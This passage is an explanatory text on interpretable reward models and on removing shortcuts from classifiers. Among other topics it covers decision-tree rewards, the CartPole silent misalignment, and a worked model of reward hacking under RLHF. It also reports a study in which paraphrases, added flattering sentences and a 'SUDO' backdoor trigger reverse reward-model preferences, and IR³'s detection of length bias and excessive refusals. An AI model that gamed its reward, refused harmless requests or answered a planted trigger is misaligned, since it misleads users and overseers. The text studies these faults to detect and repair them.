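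The equal division can give credit to the wrong leaf. Suppose each step is worth 1 point in leaf 1 and nothing in leaf 2. One ten-step example has eight steps in leaf 1 and two in leaf 2, so its score is 8. Another has two steps in leaf 1 and eight in leaf 2, so its score is 2. The method gives leaf 1 a reward of 0.68 and leaf 2 a reward of 0.32. These rewards still rank the two examples correctly, but someone reading the tree would wrongly think that leaf 2 was worth about half as much as leaf 1. A finer tree or more varied examples could reduce this error.

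Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four standard tasks with both simulated and human comparisons. They report that it learned suitable rewards from few comparisons, with some failures, and that they could use the trees to look for faults in the rewards.

A tree of this kind needs named inputs, such as speed. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) presents one that can also learn from images. Each question in the tree sends a situation left or right with some probability, so the whole tree can be trained like a neural network. If a situation has an 80% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 20% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, its "soft" reward is 0.8. The "hard" version uses only the more likely leaf, so the reward is 1.

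A reader can trace a hard reward to a single path through the tree, while a soft reward combines all the leaves. But soft rewards are better for training because they change gradually as the agent improves. Kalra and Brown describe this as a tension between performance and interpretability. They found that agents trained on tree rewards often did about as well as agents trained on neural network rewards, on tasks ranging from a simple balancing problem to two Atari games.

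In the balancing problem, CartPole, an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Kalra and Brown generated examples by moving the cart at random and had a program compare them. The rule was to prefer behaviour that kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They then trained a tree with three questions and four leaves.

The tree gave a high reward when the pole was nearly upright, but it had no clear boundary for the cart's position. With random movements, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the permitted range, so the comparisons contained little information about position. Agents trained on this reward still did well when the cart started near the centre, about as well as agents trained on a neural network reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the reward is wrong but ordinary tests do not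 show it. They also tested agents that started at the edge of the permitted range, to expose the misalignment in both kinds of reward.

The tree made this fault visible, but Kalra and Brown already knew that position should matter, because they had written the rule themselves. They also knew that their examples were biased. Someone who didn't know this would have seen a sensible tree that rewards an upright pole. Something missing from a model is harder to notice than something strange in it, such as the asthma rule.

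### Why a small error in the reward can matter

A decision tree with four leaves could not judge whether a language model's answer is accurate and useful, so developers use large neural networks as reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These networks output a single number for each answer.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple formula for an imperfect reward:

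r = aq + (1 − a)s

Here q is the real quality of an answer, s is a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to favour, and a is the weight on real quality. With a = 0.7, a good, short answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 has a reward of 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. A mediocre, long answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 scores higher, at 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, even though most of the weight is on quality.

The harm from this depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the penalty has strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so training optimizes the reward more strongly.

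Gans illustrates this with three possible answers and a = 0.6:

| Answer | Original probability | Real quality q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer has the highest reward, but the original model rarely gives it. If we drew pairs of different answers from that model, the reward would pick the better one about 92% of the time, so the reward model would do well on a held-out test. Applying the formula for several values of λ gives these averages:

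| Penalty λ | Average reward | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild training improves the answers because good answers receive higher rewards than mediocre ones. Stronger training makes rare bad answers common because they wrongly receive high rewards. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the decline. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting such an error without doing better.

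This is theory, and Gans does not measure a or s in any real reward model. In practice, a developer sees only the 0.69, not how much of it comes from quality. Making a reward model interpretable means splitting that number into parts people can judge.

### Rewards split into named criteria

A reward model can score each answer separately on criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add up the scores with chosen weights. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second wins by 0.81 to 0.62. Because the weights are visible, anyone who thinks they are wrong can argue for different ones.

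Gans argues that training a language model with one fixed set of weights on the scoring criteria makes it less useful to people who would weight them differently. He compares this with generating several answers and choosing among them once the weights are known. In his proof, however, each score measures its criterion correctly.

If a score does not measure what its name describes, the name can hide the fault. Suppose the "helpfulness" score is really 70% helpfulness and 30% length. The good, short answer from the earlier example would score 0.66 for helpfulness and the mediocre, long one 0.69. A reader would conclude that the long answer was slightly more helpful, with no sign that length had affected the score. This is the same problem as leakage in concept bottleneck models. Adding a separate criterion for length and giving it a weight of zero would not help, because length would still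 affect the helpfulness score. A better approach is to pad an answer without adding content and check whether its helpfulness score rises.

### Unstable features in reward models

Sparse autoencoders can split up a reward without criteria chosen in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to study reward models whose preferences change when someone edits the answers without changing their substance.

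The researchers tested four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including two that ranked among the best on a standard benchmark and one that earlier researchers had deliberately sabotaged. They used pairs of answers about harmful requests and factual questions, and kept only pairs for which the model originally preferred the better answer. They then tried to reverse its preference in three ways:

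- They had a language model paraphrase the words that most affected the reward, and repeated this until the preference changed.
- They added a warning that the answer might be harmful to the better answer, and a sentence calling the answer helpful and safe to the worse one.
- For the sabotaged model, they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the question.

The researchers call a feature unstable if an edit greatly changes how much it differs between the two answers. To see whether such changes were detectable, they trained a small classifier to recognise edited pairs, using either the reward model's raw internal activity or the features from a sparse autoencoder. They also trained a correction that adjusts the reward according to those features. The results for answers to harmful requests were:

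| Edit | Detected from raw activity | Detected from features | Right preference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51–56% | 92–95% | 21–65% |
| Added sentences | 69–79% | 94–98% | 81–100% |
| Trigger word | 54% | 93% | 21% |

Before the correction, the last column would have been 0%, because the researchers used only edits that had reversed the preference. A simpler method, which suppresses the features that the edits activated most, restored the right preference in 95% of the trigger cases. It did much worse on the other edits, and it lowered one model's score on a general benchmark from 83% to about 60%. The trained correction hardly affected the benchmark scores, but it reversed the right preference in 2–15% of the original, unedited pairs.

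The autoencoder's only information is the model's internal activity, so its advantage in detection comes from presenting that information in a form a small classifier can use. A high detection rate does not mean that people can understand the features. The researchers show that the features respond to the trigger word and the added sentences, but their main results do not require anyone to name a feature or judge whether it should affect the reward.

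The researchers also chose the edits, so they knew what to look for. They report that the advantage over raw activity persisted for new variants of the edits, which is useful if an attacker changes the wording, but this does not show that the method would find a completely different fault. Some of the edits may also be less harmless than the study assumes. For example, a person could reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning that it might be misleading.

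### IR³ and the preference for long answers

Length bias is one of the best-known faults in reward models. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A language model trained on that reward repeats itself and adds needless caveats.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find such faults in a language model after RLHF, without access to the reward model used to train it. For each prompt, their method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the model before RLHF, then trains a network to score the trained model's answer highest. Anything that became more common during RLHF will tend to raise this score, so the network serves as an estimate of the original reward.

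Beigi and colleagues checked this estimate on five known reward models by comparing how each model and its reconstructed reward ranked answers. The rank correlations they reported ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in their introduction that every correlation was at least 0.89. The lowest was for ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives into one score.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of features, each with a fixed weight. If a feature for restating the question has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the reward. The method also needs a set of known examples of reward hacking. It flags a feature if its average contribution to the reward for these answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if the feature for restating the question usually adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2,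 but adds an average of 0.6 on the hacked answers, the method flags it because its contribution is 2.5 standard deviations above normal.

It flagged 22 features for the length fault and 19 for a model that refused too many harmless requests. GPT-4o summarised the text that most strongly activated each length feature, and the researchers grouped the summaries into four kinds: wordy elaboration (8 features), repetition (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and padded lists (3). The 19 refusal features covered standard refusals, hedging and references to safety.

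The hacked answers already specified which fault to find, so Beigi and colleagues overstate when they write that the method found these patterns "without being told what to look for". GPT-4o also received only text from those answers, and almost any feature could look like wordiness if all the examples come from wordy answers. Checking a feature's name would require looking at what activates it in ordinary answers as well.

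The flagged features still helped detect hacked answers. For the length fault, their combined contribution had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule designed for that fault and 0.68 for the original reward. For excessive refusals, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the simple rule.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the language models to avoid the flagged features, using four methods. The share of answers that were both longer and worse than an alternative fell from 42% to between 15% and 24%. An ordinary penalty on length reduced it only to 32%. When they compared answers of the same length, the corrected models won 64–72% of the time, so the answers had improved in other ways too. The method that reduced refusals most cut the share of harmless requests refused from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

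These experiments mainly used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so they do not show how well the method works on the leading models of 2026. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. The method therefore cannot distinguish a wrong reward from a misgeneralised goal. If a model gives long answers, the reconstructed reward will favour length, whether the original reward favoured it or the model picked up the habit for some other reason. Someone with access to the original reward model could test directly whether it favours length by padding answers and scoring them again.

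### Would named features reveal an unknown fault?

The studies differ in how much the researchers knew before they looked:

| Fault | Known beforehand? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle | No | Researchers read the agent's decision tree |
| Skiing agent stops between the flags | No | The agent's behaviour was obviously wrong |
| CartPole reward ignores the cart's position | Yes | Researchers knew the correct rule and looked for it in the tree |
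| Reward models react to edits | Yes | Researchers designed the edits |
| Reward favours long answers or refusals | Yes | Researchers supplied examples of the fault |

Pong was the only case in which reading a model revealed a fault nobody had suspected, and that fault was in the agent rather than the reward. The reward-model results show that people can locate and reduce faults they already know about. Beigi and colleagues say their method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, which limits its use for unexpected faults.

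An auditor without those examples might still be able to sort their features by how much each adds to the reward, read the names and ask which ones should not matter. A feature called "restates the question" would stand out. But a sparse autoencoder can have many thousands of features, and the harmful ones may not be near the top. In Gans's example, the spurious feature decides the outcome because of an answer that the original model gives only 2% of the time. An average over ordinary answers would hardly include that answer. The auditor would do better to rank features by how much their contribution grows as training continues, because training makes the rare answer common.

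The names would also have to be accurate enough to make an auditor suspicious. If a feature responds to length, but its strongest examples are long and carefully argued answers, a language model might call it "thorough explanation", which an auditor would have no reason to question. Even in Pong, the name was only a clue, because a good player might also watch the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim. The researchers had to study how the opponent moved and then hide its paddle before they could be sure that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

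A list of the features that affect a reward also leaves out anything the reward does not measure. If a reward model for medical answers did not measure whether the dose was correct, every feature on the list could be reasonable and the reward would still be dangerous. To find that fault, an auditor would have to list what the reward should measure, then change each item in an answer and check whether the reward changes.

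## Can a shortcut be removed, and what does it cost?

Removing a known shortcut from an explainable boosting machine (EBM) can take seconds, because the model adds up separate curves and a person can change one without retraining the rest.

### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues proposed two repairs for the asthma term in their pneumonia model. A hospital could set the term to zero, so that asthma no longer changes the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. It would also have to edit any of the model's heat maps that include asthma.

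Setting the asthma term to zero is simple, but the model may still underestimate the risk for asthmatics at home. If 25% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, as assumed earlier, the term would have to be about +1.0 for the model to predict 25% for a patient who is otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%. The hospital records cannot supply this number, so it has to come from medical judgement or other data.

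*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program for making such edits in a web browser. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line or remove its dips. To remove dips, the program finds the closest curve that never falls. For example, if three neighbouring ranges with equal numbers of patients have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

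The team, which included Caruana and two physicians, tried GAM Changer on the 2015 pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and smoothed a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. They also raised the curve above age 100, where the risk had dropped to that of patients about 30 years younger. This last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, a net loss of two correct predictions. But it affected only 28 people in the sample, so overall accuracy would hardly have changed even if the edit had been bad. GAM Changer therefore also reports accuracy for the affected patients alone.

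### Other features can carry the same information

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and 5% of the asthmatics die, compared with 11% of the other patients. The records also show that 90 of the asthmatics and 10 of the other patients use an inhaler. Inhalers themselves do not affect survival.

If the hospital deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, the model uses the inhaler column instead. About 5.6% of inhaler users die (90 patients with a risk of 5% and 10 with a risk of 11%), compared with 10.9% of everyone else, so the new model still predicts a low risk for 90 of the 100 asthmatics. The inhaler column has become a proxy, a feature that stands in for another, and the fault is now harder to recognise because asthma is no longer among the features.

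Keeping the asthma column during training and setting its term to zero afterwards may work better. If the model has put the whole effect on asthma, the inhaler term is flat and zeroing the asthma term removes the effect. But training can also split the effect between correlated features, as it can when the same temperature is recorded in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If each term has half of the effect, zeroing the asthma term leaves the other half in the inhaler term, which still applies to most asthmatics.

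GAM Changer can help people find proxies. It compares the patients affected by an edit with all the patients in the data and ranks the features by how much they differ. For the edit above age 100, this ranking showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. However, the program compares one feature at a time, so it could miss several weak proxies that together identify asthmatics.

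Wang and colleagues do not describe editing the term for chronic lung disease, which had also lowered the predicted risk in 2015. The model might therefore still underestimate the risk for an asthmatic with lung disease. After an edit, a hospital should both look at the edited curve and compare the predictions for asthmatics with those for similar patients without asthma.

### Retraining a network

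A neural network has no asthma curve to edit. Many repairs instead change its training so that the shortcut no longer reduces the loss.

One of these is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the 2020 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO divides the examples by label and shortcut, and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

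minimise max(L1, L2, …, LG)

where each L is the average loss in one group. In the earlier X-ray example, the marker rule had an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%, while the shadow rule had 15% for both. Ordinary training therefore prefers the marker, and group DRO prefers the shadow.

In practice, the procedure gives each group a weight. It then repeatedly measures each group's loss, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total loss.

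This fails if the network memorises the few examples that contradict the shortcut, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. Delzer and Bender explain that Sagawa and colleagues countered this by strongly penalising large weights and stopping training early. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number the user chooses. This adds 0.35C for a group of 8 examples and 0.05C for a group of 392, so training concentrates more on the small group.

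Retraining only the last layer, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, is much quicker. The method assumes that the earlier layers detect both the shadow and the marker, and that the last layer gives the marker too much weight. The user collects equal numbers of examples from every group, keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on this balanced set. The marker matches the correct label only half the time in this set, so its weight should shrink.

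The balanced examples should ideally be new to the network. If it has already memorised them, there is almost no loss left to correct. The smallest group limits the size of the set, so if one of four groups has only 8 X-rays, the set can contain only 32 in total.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Sometimes no examples contradict the shortcut. Suppose every nurse in a collection of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier that recognises gender then makes the same predictions as one that recognises occupation, and the collection has no male nurses to include in a balanced set.

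*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called SHIFT for such cases:

1. Train a classifier on a language model's internal activity.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to split this activity into features, and find those that most affect the classifier's output.
3. Have a person examine each feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change most without it.
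4. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to zero.

For example, the person might remove a feature that responds to "she" and "her" and keep one that responds to hospital work. The example texts come from the Pile, a large general collection, so they should help the person tell a feature for "woman" from one for "nurse" even when the training biographies do not. The person has to recognise the shortcut from these examples but does not need to know it in advance.

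Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of real biographies labelled by occupation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that removing individual neurons works less well than removing autoencoder features, probably because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that SHIFT also made biased classifiers more accurate on two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Another language model, rather than a person, judged the features. Scores with and without its judgement were closely correlated (0.81), and the researchers had already used information about the unwanted signal to select features. The result therefore shows that removing the right features helps, but it is weak evidence that a person who did not know the shortcut could identify those features.

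### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it from every image's representation.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction, then retrains the network with a penalty if its output changes along that direction.
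- **CFKD** edits each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher, ideally a human expert, says that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers used five image tasks. For four of them, they created two datasets of 1,000 images each, one with two small groups that contradicted the shortcut and one with a single such group. Each small group had 10 images (1%), 8 for training and 2 for choosing settings. The fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, the follicle's size. Its two smallest groups made up about 8% and 10% of the data.

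The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on new images when the methods that needed shortcut labels had correct labels. The first four rows are for the datasets with two small groups.

| Task (shortcut) | Before | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
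| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

Most repairs helped, but even the best one misclassified more than a third of the worst group on average. The simplest method, last-layer retraining, did best on the follicles, where it had 93 training images per group instead of 8.

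The methods require different amounts and types of labelled data. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation image. Last-layer retraining needs enough labelled images for a balanced set, and the two ClArC methods need a representative sample with shortcut labels. Delzer and Bender also used group labels to choose the settings for all four methods. When they replaced the correct labels with labels from SpRAy, they could get usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With the SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the smiling task fell from 32.6% to 12.6%.

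CFKD needs no shortcut labels, but the teacher has to judge every edited image. Judging four edits for each of 1,000 images would take about 11 hours at ten seconds per edit. In this study, a network trained on unbiased data replaced the expert as teacher, but a hospital with such data could train its own classifier on them.

Bender also helped develop CFKD, and the set-up put the two older methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had often memorised, and group DRO started from a network that was already biased. CFKD also failed on one dataset, the tissue images with a single small group, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge the edited images.

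### The cost depends on the test

In the X-ray example, replacing the marker rule with the shadow rule lowers accuracy by 10 points at the original hospital and raises it by 35 points at hospitals where the marker appears at random. For a mix of future patients from these hospitals, the marker rule gives more correct diagnoses overall only if more than 78% come from the original hospital. Even then, it would miss every pneumonia patient without a marker.

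A poor method of removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on images like the original ones by much more than it raises accuracy on a balanced test. For the squares in the first row of the table, the original network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, most of which contained the shortcut. On a balanced test, with groups of equal size, it scored 51.1%, which Group DRO raised to 61.3%. Since no group was below 50.3%, the two large groups, where the shortcut works, can have averaged at most about 72%. Accuracy on images like the original ones must therefore have fallen by at least about 25 points. CFKD reached 94.5% on the balanced test, and its figures imply at least 89% on images like the original ones.

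Removing a shortcut does not always lower accuracy on the original kind of data. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for parts of a photograph whose removal pushes the prediction towards a wrong class, for example from "goose" to "coot". They replace those parts with blurred or averaged pixels and train the network to answer "goose" anyway. They report that this raised one network's accuracy by 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes.

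Robustness and ordinary accuracy can both improve because a photograph often contains several genuine cues, such as a bird's head, neck and wings, and the network had not been using all of them. The method shows that making a network more robust need not lower its ordinary accuracy. It does not target a particular shortcut, so it does not show that a network can lose a useful one without becoming less accurate.

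The choice of test also affects comparisons between interpretable models and black boxes. If a hospital sets the asthma term to zero, its EBM will probably predict deaths less accurately on its own records, because asthmatics did die less often there. A black box that still uses the asthma shortcut could therefore score higher on a random split of those records, and someone might attribute the difference to the EBM being interpretable. But removing the shortcut from the black box would probably lower its accuracy on that test too.

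### When to leave a feature in

A feature can be a fault for one use and valid for another, as the asthma term is for a hospital and an insurer.

An automatic rule cannot distinguish a shortcut from valid evidence by the size of a feature's weight, which only reflects how much the model relies on that feature. Rodriguez-Alvarez deleted every feature whose weight in a linear model was more than twice the average size, then trained a neural network on the rest. In the census data, capital gains had a weight of 23.6, above the threshold of 8.7. The retrained network was about 82.7% accurate and no longer reacted to fake capital gains, since it did not have that column. But capital gains are a form of income, so the rule may have deleted valid evidence.

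A feature may also be misleading for one class and useful for another. Grass in the background is a shortcut for recognising cows but reasonable evidence of a football pitch. P-ClArC removes the same direction from every image, so it could make the network worse at recognising football pitches. RR-ClArC can limit the correction to chosen classes.

Wang and colleagues describe a physician who had to make such choices in a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk curve was nearly flat for children who took 8 to 28 more breaths a minute than normal for their age. The team decided not to replace this part with a straight line, because children with asthma or mild lung infections often breathe at these rates and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. They also kept a jump in risk at very high blood pressure,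 although those readings were probably errors, because the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case. In screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms can do more harm, the team would consider edits that reduce false alarms instead.

Users sometimes edit a model because of their views about how to treat people. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a loan repayment model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. GAM Changer records every edit and lets users explain it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop someone from deliberately adding a harmful bias.
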